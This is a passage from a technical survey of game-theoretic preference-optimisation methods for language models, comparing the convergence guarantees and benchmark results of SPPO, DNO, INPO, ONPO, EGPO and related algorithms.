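All three papers reported results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The length-controlled win rate corrects statistically for the judge's bias towards long answers. The arrows in the table point from the starting model to the final one.

| Method | Starting model | Rounds | Labeller | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
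|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 3 | PairRM, 0.4 billion parameters | 17.1% → 28.5% | 1,676 → 2,163 |
| DNO | Orca-2.5, 7 billion parameters | 3 | GPT-4 Turbo | 10.8% → 22.6% | 1,174 → 2,228 |
| DNO, ten times the data | Orca-2.5, 7 billion parameters | 6 | GPT-4 Turbo | 10.8% → 33.1% | 1,174 → 2,683 |
| INPO | Fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B | 3 | Preference model, 8 billion parameters | 16.0% → 42.6% | – |

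The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the starting models and labellers differ. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods more fairly, using the same LLaMA starting model and the same preference model. SPPO reached 32.8% and DPO in rounds reached 28.5%. INPO's lead over SPPO shrank to 2.6 points (41.8% against 39.2%) when they started from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training. Removing the penalty towards π_ref, which is essential to the last-iterate theorem, lowered INPO's main result by only one point, to 41.6%, so the penalty explains little of INPO's lead.

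A policy can do better under the preference model used in training without writing better answers. Wu, Sun and colleagues also ran IPO in rounds, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 23.8% after the first round to 20.1% after the third, while its responses grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters. Yet PairRM, the model that labelled the training data, ranked the third-round IPO policy above the third-round SPPO policy. Wu, Sun and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's bias towards longer responses.

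The DNO experiments used GPT-4 Turbo as teacher, labeller, opponent and judge. In the six-round run, the AlpacaEval win rate tripled. The score on MT-Bench, where an AI judge gives marks out of ten for answers to 80 questions, rose only from 6.88 to 6.97.

Rosset and colleagues also tested whether the order of the data matters. They pooled the pairs from all three rounds and trained the starting model on them in a single pass. The resulting model had a lower win rate than the one trained in rounds (18.6% against 22.6%) but a higher MT-Bench score (7.70 against 7.48). Updating the policy between batches may therefore have a benefit beyond the data it produces, but the two benchmarks gave conflicting results.

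In 2024, Tsai and colleagues ran a reproduction with GPT-4o in all four roles. Three rounds raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 31.7% to 45.3%. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 rose from 6.8% to 18.4%, but its average response grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. Leaving out the teacher's responses lowered Llama's score by about seven points, and leaving out pairs from earlier rounds lowered it by about ten. The latter fits the theoretical result that older data can stabilise repeated training. These figures come from single runs, and a judge may favour a model trained on the judge's own answers. With Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the labeller, the gain was 8.4 points instead of 13.6.

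### Adding more past policies

INPO ties each new policy to the previous policy and the reference. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends this to several policies. It describes training as a game in which each policy plays against a population, made up in the main version of policies from earlier rounds. The loss compares the new policy's log-odds for a pair with a weighted sum of the earlier policies' log-odds. This is meant to stop the policy from overreacting to its latest opponent.

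The responses in each batch still come only from the current policy, so in practice the earlier policies serve more to slow the new policy's movement than to act as opponents. The convergence guarantee covers only the average policy, and only in an idealised version where all players share one judge. The rate is the usual 1/√T.

Three rounds of training from Gemma-2-9B-it, with a score model as labeller and GPT-5-mini as judge, gave a small gain over INPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 (57.3% against 56.1%) and a larger one on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical questions (52.3% against 48.0%). The starting model scored 50.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 45.0% on Arena-Hard. These gains do not show that a population of policies handles cyclic preferences better, because a score model cannot produce such preferences. Wu, Huang and colleagues emphasise that their method was the only one in this comparison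 to score above zero on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but its score of 3.33% represents one problem out of 30.

A second version gives every player its own score model, to represent judges with different standards. It reached up to 59.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 but has no convergence guarantee, because the players' payoffs no longer sum to a constant.

### The error left in every round

The convergence theorems for SPPO and INPO assume that training finds the exact minimum of each round's loss, but the experiments depended on training not reaching it. With SPPO's step size of 1,000, a response that wins 60% of the time has a target of e¹⁰⁰ times its current probability. DNO's loss has no finite minimum for a pair whose label never varies.

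INPO's experiments used a constant step size of 200, in the notation used here, and τ = 0.0017. In the three-response cycle, an exact round with these settings would multiply a small deviation from the equilibrium by about 46. The policies in the actual runs moved much less because training stopped early. SPPO and DNO made at most one pass over each batch, and SPPO and INPO used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Early stopping therefore determines how far the policy moves in each round, an effect the theorems do not describe.

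The batches also differ from those in the derivations. The mirror-descent step minimises INPO's loss if both responses are independent samples from π_t. In the experiments, the policy generated eight responses to each prompt, a knockout tournament of eleven comparisons picked the best and the worst, and training used only that pair. Selecting responses this way gives a clearer signal per pair, but the mirror-descent step no longer minimises the loss.

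Suppose each round's update is correct except for an error of at most ε in the log-probability of each response. This adds at most ε to KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) in INPO's one-step inequality. Each later round multiplies the earlier error by at most 1 − ητ, so with constant steps the errors add up to at most ε/(ητ), or 3ε when ητ = 1/3. With the theorem's decreasing steps, old errors shrink more and more slowly, and the bound on their total grows to about εT/3. Later rounds would have to be increasingly accurate to keep the 1/T rate.

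The same error also weakens the guarantee for the average policy. Without the penalty, it adds 2ε/η to the bound on the duality gap, so the bound is more sensitive to error when steps are smaller. Even with the best step size and unlimited rounds, the bound cannot fall below √(2ε), which is 0.14 for ε = 0.01. If every token's probability is off by 0.1% in the same direction, ε reaches 0.25 over 250 tokens.

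Rosset and colleagues come closest to covering this error. They prove that, with n pairs, the squared distance between the learned policy and the exact next one is at most proportional to a coverage coefficient divided by n. The theorem applies to one round, and they expect, but do not prove, that the errors add to the guarantee for exact updates. It also bounds an average distance, which can be small even when the log-probability of a rare response is badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues leave the analysis of finite samples to future work.

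Labelling mistakes carry over in the same way, since each round starts from the previous round's model. Rosset and colleagues found that the only remedy was to return to the round where the mistake first occurred and retrain from there.

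## Look-ahead updates: ONPO, EGPO and optimistic multiplicative weights

INPO and SPPO train each new policy to beat the previous one, then use the new policy as the next opponent. When preferences are cyclic, responding to the previous policy can drive the new one away from the equilibrium. A look-ahead update instead predicts the next policy and responds to that prediction.

*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) traces look-ahead updates to Korpelevich's 1976 extragradient method, which takes a trial step before each real one. In 1980, Popov showed that the trial step can reuse the previous update, which saves a measurement. Methods that do this are called optimistic because they treat the last round as a good forecast of the next.

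### Why looking ahead reverses the spiral

Without a penalty, a plain step in the three-response cycle multiplies a small deviation from the equilibrium by 1 + iω, where ω = ηa/√3 and iω is the push at right angles. With a = 0.4 and η = 1, ω² is 0.16/3, or about 0.053. The squared deviation therefore grows by a factor of

1 + ω² ≈ 1.053

An extragradient step uses the plain step only as a forecast. It then goes back to the starting policy and applies the push that the forecast policy would produce. The forecast deviation is 1 + iω times the original, so the complete step multiplies the original by

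1 + iω(1 + iω) = 1 − ω² + iω

The squared deviation now changes by a factor of

(1 − ω²)² + ω² = 1 − ω² + ω⁴ ≈ 0.9495

The forecast has already turned slightly around the equilibrium, so a push at right angles to it leans inwards.

The same thing happens further from the equilibrium. At the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a plain step with η = 1 raises KL(π* ‖ π) from 0.241 to 0.249. Against the forecast policy, y₃'s win rate is 0.66 instead of 0.62, and y₁'s is 0.55 instead of 0.58. Applying these win rates to the original policy lowers the divergence to 0.233.

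The optimistic version does about as well as the extragradient version near the equilibrium. Its long-run factor for the squared deviation is (1 + √(1 − 4ω²))/2, or 0.943. However, it converges only for η below 2.5, while the extragradient version converges for η below 4.3.

A KL penalty makes looking ahead less important. With τ = 0.2 and η = 1, a plain step shrinks a small deviation by 17%, and an extragradient step shrinks it by 23%. With τ = 0.01, the plain step enlarges it by 2%, and the extragradient step shrinks it by 4%. Looking ahead does not stop the deviation from growing when the steps are far too large. If each half of the update solves its round exactly at τ = 0.2, the result is the same as two ordinary exact rounds, and the deviation grows by a third.

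### ONPO: training twice on each batch

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, turned the optimistic update into a successor to INPO called optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO). It keeps a base policy b_t alongside the policy π_t that generates the data:

π_t(y) ∝ b_t(y) exp( η p(y ≻ π_{t−1}) )

b_{t+1}(y) ∝ b_t(y) exp( η p(y ≻ π_t) )

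The base accumulates the win rates observed so far. The policy adds a forecast that the next win rates will equal the last ones. Combining the two lines gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( 2η p(y ≻ π_t) − η p(y ≻ π_{t−1}) )

so each new policy counts the latest win rates twice and takes back the previous forecast.

As in INPO, yes-or-no labels can replace the win rates. In each round, π_t generates one batch of pairs and the judge labels it once. Training b_t on this batch gives b_{t+1}, and training b_{t+1} on the same batch gives π_{t+1}. Each round uses as many labels as a round of INPO but has two training problems.

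In self-play with small enough steps, the forecast improves the guarantee for the average policy, whose duality gap falls as 1/T instead of 1/√T. Without a forecast, every round can add to the regret because the learner responds to an out-of-date opponent. With a forecast, the added regret depends on how much the win rates changed since the last round, and they change only if the policy moves. The regret bound also contains a negative term that grows with this movement. At small enough step sizes, this term cancels the forecast error, so the total regret stays bounded.

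Zhang and colleagues state the bound as 4√D/T for η = min(1/2, √D), where D is the largest KL divergence of any rival from the starting policy. This cannot hold for large D. Suppose one response beats all the others every time but starts with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, so D = 100. Under the stated bound, the gap would be at most 0.4 after 100 rounds. But the response's win rate is about 1/2 higher than the average of the others, so with η = 1/2 its log-odds rise by only about 1/4 per round. After 100 rounds its probability is still around e⁻⁷⁵ and the gap is almost 1. The usual regret argument gives 4D/T when D is above 1/4, which preserves the 1/T rate.

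With three equally likely responses, the corrected bound reaches 0.1 after 44 rounds, compared with 220 for plain mirror descent. After only three rounds it is about 1.5, which exceeds the largest possible gap. If a rival's favourite response starts with probability e⁻⁵⁰, the corrected bound takes 2,000 rounds to reach 0.1, compared with 10,000 for plain mirror descent.

ONPO leaves out the KL penalty. With a penalty, the forecast error includes the change in each response's log-probability. This change can be large for a rare response even when the policy as a whole barely moves, so the cancellation fails. Zhang and colleagues argue that the penalty is unnecessary because the update already keeps each policy close to earlier ones. But small steps slow the policy's movement without limiting how far it eventually goes.

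The first version of the paper gave no guarantee for the final policy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues added one in the NeurIPS version later that year. If the equilibrium is unique and η is at most 1/8, the final policy approaches it at a geometric rate that depends on an unspecified constant of the game.

The experiments started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. An 8-billion-parameter preference model chose the pairs by tournament, as in the INPO experiments. The table gives win rates in per cent, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2.0.

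| Method | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO in rounds | 32.0 | 22.2 | 28.3 | 31.9 |
| SPPO | 33.1 | 24.5 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| INPO | 35.3 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 37.0 |
| ONPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 48.6 | 36.4 |

ONPO's lead on AlpacaEval is substantial, and it averaged slightly higher than the original Mistral model over six academic benchmarks (55.4 against 54.6). Zhang and colleagues connect the lead to the better bound on the duality gap. This connection is doubtful, because the bound is uninformative for a run of a few rounds, and the experiments used η between 67 and 200, while the theorem requires η to be at most 1/2.

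A simpler explanation is that ONPO trains twice on each batch and so moves further. In one exact round, it takes a step of 2η, compared with η for INPO. ONPO still beat the best baseline on Mistral at η = 67, which is some evidence against this explanation. But η has a limited effect when training stops well before the minimum of the loss, so the experiment does not show whether the forecast or the extra training produced the gain.

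### EGPO: a trial step with the penalty kept

Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO), from Zhou and colleagues, looks ahead in the regularised game. It simplifies a method that Cen, Wei and Chi published in 2021 for two players, since a symmetric game needs only one policy. Writing θ_t(y) for the logit of response y, the two half-steps are

θ_{t+1/2}(y) = (1 − ητ) θ_t(y) + ητ [ θ_ref(y) + p(y ≻ π_t)/τ ]

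θ_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) θ_t(y) + ητ [ θ_ref(y) + p(y ≻ π_{t+1/2})/τ ]

Each line is a damped mirror-descent step from the same starting point, and only the opponent differs. With exact win rates and small enough steps, Zhou and colleagues prove that

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π* ‖ π_0)

The last iterate thus converges linearly, meaning that its error shrinks by a constant factor at each step, without the residual error that Nash-MD has at a constant step size.

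The proof subtracts the equilibrium condition from the second half-step and multiplies by π_{t+1/2} − π*. The preferences drop out because the win rate is zero when the same difference between two policies is put on both sides. This leaves the shrinking divergence and an error of η times the product of two distances, from π_t to π_{t+1/2} and from π_{t+1/2} to π_{t+1}. The equation also contains negative terms that grow with the squares of these distances, and for small η they outweigh the error.

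The theorem requires η to be at most 1/(τ + 2K + 1), where K is the number of responses. With τ = 0.2, a hundredfold reduction takes about 160 steps for three responses and 46,000 for a thousand. For text, the limit on η would be too small to be practical. This dependence on K appears avoidable, because the proof uses the sum of a whole row to measure the preference matrix, when the largest entry would be enough. Since each entry differs from 1/2 by at most 1/2, the same argument then allows η up to 1/(τ + 2) for any K, and the hundredfold reduction takes about 50 steps.

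Sokota and colleagues proved that plain damped steps also converge linearly, as did *COMAL*, although Zhou and colleagues claim only that the average converges for mirror descent. EGPO's advantage is that its step size η need not shrink with τ. At τ = 0.01, the *COMAL* theorem limits η to 0.02, while the tightened EGPO condition allows 0.5. For small τ, the number of steps therefore grows as 1/τ for EGPO, compared with 1/τ² for plain damped steps. In simulations with random preferences among ten responses, EGPO's lead was largest at τ = 0.01, and mirror descent did about as well when the penalty was stronger.

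This matters for reaching an equilibrium of the original game, which has no penalty. With a uniform reference policy, the penalty changes the duality gap by at most 2τ log K. Zhou and colleagues set τ = ε/(4 log K), so the penalty accounts for at most half of an allowed gap of ε, and run EGPO until the regularised gap is below ε/2. The number of steps is proportional to 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. For three responses and a gap of 0.1, their theorem requires about 3,000 steps.

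Noisy win rates add a floor of 4σ² log(3K)/τ to the bound, where σ² is the variance parameter of the noise. A single yes-or-no label per response has σ² = 1/4, so with three responses and τ = 0.2 the floor is 11, which is too high to be useful. Lowering it to 0.1 takes about 110 labels per response in each half-step. The theorem also assumes that the noise averages to zero, so it does not cover a judge with a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

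### EGPO as an online IPO gradient

Both half-steps can be gradient steps on an IPO loss. Take the generalised loss in which a distribution ρ supplies the pair and μ supplies the opponent, and let

e(y) = u(y) − p(y ≻ μ)/τ

be the error in the best-response condition for y. The loss is the average of (e(y) − e(y'))². If y and y' come independently from the uniform distribution over K responses, this average is twice the variance of e:

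L = 2 [ (1/K) Σ_y e(y)² − ē² ]

where ē is the mean of e. Raising the logit θ(y) raises u(y) by the same amount, apart from a constant that all responses share and that cancels in the loss. The derivative is therefore

∂L/∂θ(y) = (4/K) ( e(y) − ē )

A gradient step of size ητK/4 subtracts ητ e(y) from each logit and adds the same constant to all of them, which leaves the policy unaffected. Substituting the definition of e(y) gives

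(1 − ητ) θ(y) + ητ [ θ_ref(y) + p(y ≻ μ)/τ ]

This is an EGPO half-step. Setting μ = π_t gives the trial step, and setting μ = π_{t+1/2} gives the actual update, with both gradients taken at θ_t. The match depends on sampling the pairs uniformly.

Labels can again replace win rates. The judge compares each of y and y' with the same third response from μ, and the difference between the two results replaces the difference in win rates. Each pair then needs two judgements instead of one. SPPO, ONPO and INPO must solve an optimisation problem in every round, whereas this form needs only one gradient for each half-step.

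Uniform sampling works when there are only ten possible responses, but it doesn't work for text. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about 10³⁴⁶ strings of 64 tokens (the maximum response length in Zhou and colleagues' experiments), and almost all of them are gibberish.

Instead of sampling uniformly, Zhou and colleagues sample from the current policy at temperature 2, using only the ten most likely tokens at each step. This is far from uniform. Temperature 2 takes the square root of each token's probability before rescaling, so two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. Over 64 such choices, the most likely response is still 3⁶⁴ times as probable as the least likely. The sampler also changes with the policy, and it never produces a response that needs a token outside the top ten. The convergence theorem therefore does not apply to the experiments.

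### The Gemma-2-2B test

Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma for ten epochs with τ = 0.1 and used the same judge for training and evaluation. They evaluated on 100 prompts with ten responses each. The table shows how each method's best checkpoint did against the reference policy. The last column gives the range over four direct comparisons, which pair each of EGPO's two best checkpoints with each of the other method's two best.

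| Method | Best win rate against the reference | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD, IPO form | 72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| Online IPO, approximately uniform pairs (mirror descent) | 72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| Magnetic preference optimisation | 71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| Online IPO, pairs from the policy | 66.8% | 64.8–66.2% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |

EGPO had the highest win rate against the reference after every epoch, which is better evidence than a result from a single best checkpoint. However, its lead over magnetic preference optimisation, which uses a second, slowly moving reference policy, is within the margin of error, and EGPO did less well in later tests.

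The comparison with mirror descent is the most informative because the two methods share a loss and a sampler but differ in the trial step. The simulations had shown little difference between them at τ = 0.1, so the gap of about five points is larger than expected. Each method was run only once, so the gap could partly reflect chance.

Zhou and colleagues also see non-transitive preferences in the results, because magnetic preference optimisation beat Nash-MD directly but did less well against the reference than Nash-MD did. Both methods beat the reference, so the results do not form a cycle. They violate only strong transitivity, and by margins small enough to be noise.

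Success in this evaluation means being preferred by a cautious judge. One test prompt was a question about how to design the escape in a game about robbing a shop. The model trained with EGPO replied that this would be a crime and suggested a puzzle game instead, while the model trained with magnetic preference optimisation started to outline game mechanics.

### Optimistic multiplicative weights without a penalty

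Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, removed the penalty. They studied optimistic multiplicative weights, whose exact updates are the same as ONPO's. They replaced ONPO's two optimisation problems per round with two gradients of the generalised IPO loss, using uniformly sampled pairs and an opponent from the latest trial step.

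The theorem assumes that at least one equilibrium gives every response positive probability. For η below 1, the final policy then converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game after an initial period. Earlier proofs also required the equilibrium to be unique.

The new constants are far better than the old ones but still large. Let q be the probability of the rarest response at the equilibrium. Wei, Lee and colleagues' earlier bound on the initial period contains a factor of e^(4 log K / q), which is about 10⁴⁰ for ten equally likely responses. The corresponding factor in the new bound is K²/q⁶, which is 10⁸ for ten equally likely responses and 10²⁴ for a thousand. The later rate of improvement is proportional to q³. Chen and colleagues believe that neither bound is tight.

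*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves that optimistic and extragradient updates both converge linearly in a wider class of games, which includes every two-player zero-sum game with a full-support equilibrium. It also proves that plain updates move away from the equilibrium at a geometric rate in many of these games.

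The full-support assumption is implausible for text. If the equilibrium policy gives every response positive probability, every response must win exactly half its comparisons with that policy. This is because no response can win more than half, and the average of their win rates, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is the policy's win rate against itself, which is 1/2. A string of random characters would therefore have to beat the equilibrium policy half the time. If even one response loses to all the others, no full-support equilibrium exists.

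The assumption can easily fail even when all the responses are sensible. With an even number of responses, the conditions p(y ≻ π) = 1/2 generally have no solution. With an odd number K and random margins that are equally likely to favour either side, they have one solution up to scale, and every pattern of positive and negative entries is equally likely. The solution is a policy only if all its entries have the same sign. The assumption therefore holds with probability 1/2^(K−1), which is about one in a thousand for eleven responses.

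A weaker guarantee holds without full support. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, proved that the final policy converges if the constant step size is small enough, but did not give a rate.

Chen and colleagues tested the method only in simulations, with up to 100 responses and mostly with preferences built to satisfy the assumption. Optimistic multiplicative weights converged linearly when each response had its own parameter and beat the other methods when a small neural network represented the policy. EGPO and the other regularised methods stopped at a gap that depended on τ. SPPO and ONPO failed to converge with ten gradient steps per round. ONPO's update matches that of optimistic multiplicative weights when each round is solved exactly, so its failure must come from solving the rounds inaccurately.

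### The rates side by side

The table lists the guarantees for exact updates, without constants or logarithmic factors. A dash means no stated rate. The last entry for mirror descent follows from combining the *COMAL* theorem with EGPO's choice of τ.

| Method | Policy that converges | Error after T steps, with the penalty | Steps to a gap of ε in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | final | 1/T | – |
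| Mirror descent with η proportional to τ | final | (1 − ητ/2)^T | 1/ε² |
| SPPO | average | – | 1/ε² |
| INPO | final | 1/T | – |
| Magnetic preference optimisation | final | (1 + ητ)^(−T) | 1/ε² |
| ONPO | average | – | 1/ε |
| EGPO | final | (1 − ητ)^T | 1/ε |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | final | – | log(1/ε), given full support and after an initial period |

Online IPO with pairs from the current policy is left out because it has no proven convergence rate, although it is the easiest of these methods to run on text.

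### How slow linear convergence can be

The last row of the table hides a constant that can be arbitrarily large. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, using a game where each player has two options. The table below gives the first player's loss, which the second player tries to increase, for a small positive δ.

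| | Second player: option 1 | Second player: option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First player: option 1 | 0.5 + δ | 0.5 |
| First player: option 2 | 0 | 1 |

At the only equilibrium, the first player chooses option 2 with a probability of about δ, and the second player mixes almost evenly. Starting from even mixtures, optimistic multiplicative weights goes through three stages:

1. The second player moves towards option 2, so the first player moves almost entirely to option 1.
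2. The second player now does better with option 1, but by at most δ per round, so moving back takes about 1/δ rounds. Throughout this time, the first player accumulates evidence in favour of option 1.
3. The second player passes the even mixture, and option 2 becomes better for the first player. The accumulated evidence takes about another 1/δ rounds to cancel, and meanwhile the second player overshoots.

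After about 1/δ rounds, the duality gap is still above a fixed constant. The policies then circle the equilibrium in shrinking loops. So no bound that depends only on the number of options and rounds can guarantee that the final policy converges.

The two players have different roles here, but the example carries over to preferences among four responses. Each response stands for a pair of options, one for each role. When two responses are compared, each plays its first-player option against the other's second-player option, and its chance of winning is 1/2 plus half the difference between the other's loss and its own. If the policy starts out uniform, the two halves of the pair evolve independently, exactly as the two players did.

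This is consistent with the theorem of Chen and colleagues, since the equilibrium has full support and its rarest response has a probability of about δ/2. Their bound allows a very long initial period when q is small. An equilibrium that used every possible text would give most texts an extremely low probability, so the slow case would be normal for language models.

Cai and colleagues trace the delay to a lack of forgetting. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent avoids it by adding updates directly to the probabilities, so that once a probability reaches zero, further losses do not accumulate. Its gap falls as 1/√T, with a constant that depends only on the size of the game. But it has to project each update back onto valid probabilities, which is impractical for a neural network. The KL penalty in EGPO also causes forgetting. Each step multiplies the influence of old win rates by 1 − ητ, so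 evidence fades after about 1/(ητ) steps, but the penalty also changes the equilibrium.

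## Neural policies and a second, slowly moving anchor

The convergence theorems for Nash-MD, INPO, EGPO and optimistic multiplicative weights assume that training can adjust each of a policy's probabilities separately, but a language model computes all its probabilities from the same weights. Tiapkin and colleagues analyse online IPO for policies of this kind. They prove that the final policy converges if the KL penalty is strong enough, then remove that requirement by adding a second penalty that keeps the policy close to a recent copy of itself.

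### What shared weights change

The regularised payoff against a fixed opponent has a single peak as a function of the probabilities, but as a function of the weights it can have nearly flat regions and more than one peak. Suppose there are two responses, the judge prefers y₁ 90% of the time, and a single weight z gives y₁ the probability σ(z). Ignoring the penalty, the payoff against any opponent is 0.4σ(z) plus a constant. Its slope is 0.1 at z = 0 but about 5,500 times smaller at z = −10, where the policy almost never gives y₁. Training there barely changes z, even though the policy is far from the best one. When many responses share weights, training can also get stuck at a point where every small change lowers the payoff and only a large one would raise it.

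Self-play adds a second difficulty: the opponent is the current policy, so the best response moves with every update, whereas in ordinary training the best achievable score is fixed. Tiapkin and colleagues measure progress by half the duality gap, which is how much the best response to the current policy gains over it. A new policy can therefore beat the old one and still have a larger gap, as happened after the mirror-descent step in the three-response cycle.

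### Convergence under a strong penalty

Online IPO matches self-play on average, as Calandriello and colleagues proved. Tiapkin and colleagues show that it also matches a standard policy gradient on every sampled pair. Let p be the judge's verdict on the pair, either a label or a probability, and let d = u(y) − u(y') as before. Up to a constant, the loss for the pair is (d − (p − 1/2)/τ)², and its gradient is

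(2/τ) ( τd + 1/2 − p ) ( ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y') )

This is exactly the two-sample policy gradient with a leave-one-out baseline. A theorem about this policy gradient therefore also applies to online IPO, except that the analysed version clips the middle factor so that a pair with an extreme log-ratio cannot dominate a step.

The theorem makes five assumptions:

- A small change in the weights changes the policy by at most G times as much.
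- The gradient of the payoff changes smoothly, at a rate of at most L.
- The gradient is large whenever the policy is far from its best response. Its squared length is at least 2m times half the duality gap, apart from an error for policies that the network cannot represent. This condition, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, takes the place of concavity.
- Any correction that the method applies after a step does not increase the gap.
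- The sampled gradient has little bias, and its noise has light tails and a variance that falls in proportion to the batch size.

The penalty must also be strong enough that τm ≥ G². A short calculation shows why. Let S be half the duality gap and g the gradient. A small step of size s gains s‖g‖² against a frozen opponent. The movement of the best response can cost at most half the product of two distances. One is how far the policy moved, at most Gs‖g‖, and the other is how far the policy is from its best response, at most √(2S/τ). Since S is at most ‖g‖²/(2m), the cost is at most

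s‖g‖² × G / (2√(τm))

When τm ≥ G², the moving best response therefore cancels at most half the gain.

With exact gradients and s = 1/(2L), each step shrinks the gap by a fraction of at least m/(4L), down to a floor set by what the network cannot represent. With sampled comparisons, the gap after t steps shrinks roughly as 1/t, with any chosen probability below 1, if the step size shrinks as 1/t and the batch size grows in proportion to t.

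If each response has its own logit, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε steps and 1/ε² comparisons. For the networks covered by the theorem, trained on many prompts, it takes about 1/ε² steps and 1/ε⁴ comparisons, so halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons. The second rate is worse because the reference policy may make some responses extremely unlikely on some prompts. The clipping threshold has to rise as the target error falls, which increases the noise.

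Batches have to grow because the best response also changes with noise in the update. The proof bounds this effect by a term proportional to the step size, whereas the noise term for a fixed objective is proportional to its square. Smaller steps do not reduce the total effect, because more of them are needed. The extra noise term may come from the way the proof bounds the movement, though Tiapkin and colleagues consider it intrinsic to self-play. With a separate logit for each response, the value of the best response changes smoothly with the logits, so zero-mean noise raises and lowers it equally to first order. An analysis that used this cancellation should allow fixed batches with shrinking steps.

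### How strong the penalty would have to be

In the three-response cycle with a uniform reference policy, G is 1 and the proof gives m = τe^(−2/τ)/144. The condition then requires τ to be at least 13. A penalty this strong lets training change the odds between two responses by no more than 8%. With K equally likely responses, the threshold for τ is roughly K(K + 1), or a million for K = 1,000. These figures also assume a correction after each step that raises the probability of any response that has fallen below a floor. This correction is impossible to apply over all possible texts.

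For neural networks, the theorem requires every change in the weights to have a noticeable effect on the policy. The Fisher information matrix measures this effect, and its smallest eigenvalue, f, must be positive. If M bounds the length of ∇log π, the condition becomes τ ≥ √2·M²/f. The matrix has one eigenvalue per weight and their sum is at most M², so with d weights f is at most M²/d, and τ must be at least √2·d. Many networks also fail the requirement that f be positive, because doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next can leave the output unchanged. The theorem therefore has little bearing on language models at any useful τ.

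Tiapkin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the condition is necessary for the method or only for the proof. They point out that Sokota and colleagues needed no such condition for a similar algorithm that adjusts probabilities directly.

Near the equilibrium, the condition appears unnecessary even with shared weights. If the network can represent the equilibrium exactly, then to a first approximation the win rates push the weights at right angles to their deviation from it, while the penalty pushes the policy back towards it. Small enough steps therefore shrink small deviations for any positive τ. Whether training converges from a distant starting point remains an open question.

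### The proximal-point step

The proximal-point method, which Martinet introduced in 1970, replaces one hard game with a series of easier ones. Starting from a policy π_k, each step finds the equilibrium of a game with the payoff

J(π, π') − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_k) + (1/η) KL(π' ‖ π_k)

The solution π_{k+1} then becomes the anchor for the next game. The two penalties have a combined strength of τ + 1/η, so a small η makes each game strongly regularised even when τ is small. The extra penalty does not change the final target, because it vanishes once the policy stops changing.

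Without the permanent penalty (τ = 0), the solution satisfies

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y) exp( η p(y ≻ π_{k+1}) )

This differs from mirror descent only in the opponent, which is the new policy instead of the old one. Near the uniform equilibrium of the three-response cycle, a mirror-descent step multiplies a deviation by 1 + iω, where ω = ηa/√3. A proximal step divides it by 1 − iω instead. With η = 1, this multiplies the squared deviation by

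1 / (1 + a²/3) ≈ 0.949

EGPO approximates the same update by taking one trial step to estimate the new policy. The table shows how each step changes the size of a small deviation when τ = 0.

| Step size η | Mirror descent | Extragradient | Exact proximal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3% | −3% | −3% |
| 2 | +10% | −9% | −9% |
| 5 | +53% | +20% | −35% |

The approximation works for small steps and fails for large ones, whereas the exact step always moves closer. This is true for any preferences. Since π_{k+1} is the best response to itself in the game with two penalties, the identity behind IPO's closed form gives

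(τ + 1/η) KL(π* ‖ π_{k+1}) = 1/2 − J(π*, π_{k+1}) + (1/η) [ KL(π* ‖ π_k) − KL(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k) ]

Because π* is the equilibrium, the first two terms on the right sum to at most zero. Dropping them and the last divergence shows that each step divides KL(π* ‖ π_k) by at least 1 + ητ.

Solving each game exactly is as hard as solving the original one, so Tiapkin and colleagues allow for errors. At an exact solution, the following quantity is the same for every response:

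p(y ≻ π_{k+1}) − τ log( π_{k+1}(y)/π_ref(y) ) − (1/η) log( π_{k+1}(y)/π_k(y) )

If half its range is at most e, the divergence still shrinks by a factor of 1 + ητ/2 per step, down to a floor of 2e²/τ². With τ = 0.01, e must be about 0.0007 to lower the floor to 0.01.

In the combined method, online IPO solves each inner game. For τ up to 1, the proof sets η small enough for the inner game to meet the strong-penalty condition, so τ no longer needs a lower bound. The number of steps and comparisons grows with 1/ε as before, but the constants are large. In the three-response cycle with τ = 0.2, the inner game needs a total strength of at least 13, so 1/η must be at least 12.8. Each proximal step is then guaranteed to shrink the divergence by only about 1.5%. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction therefore takes about 300 steps, each with its own inner training run.

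### Nash Prox

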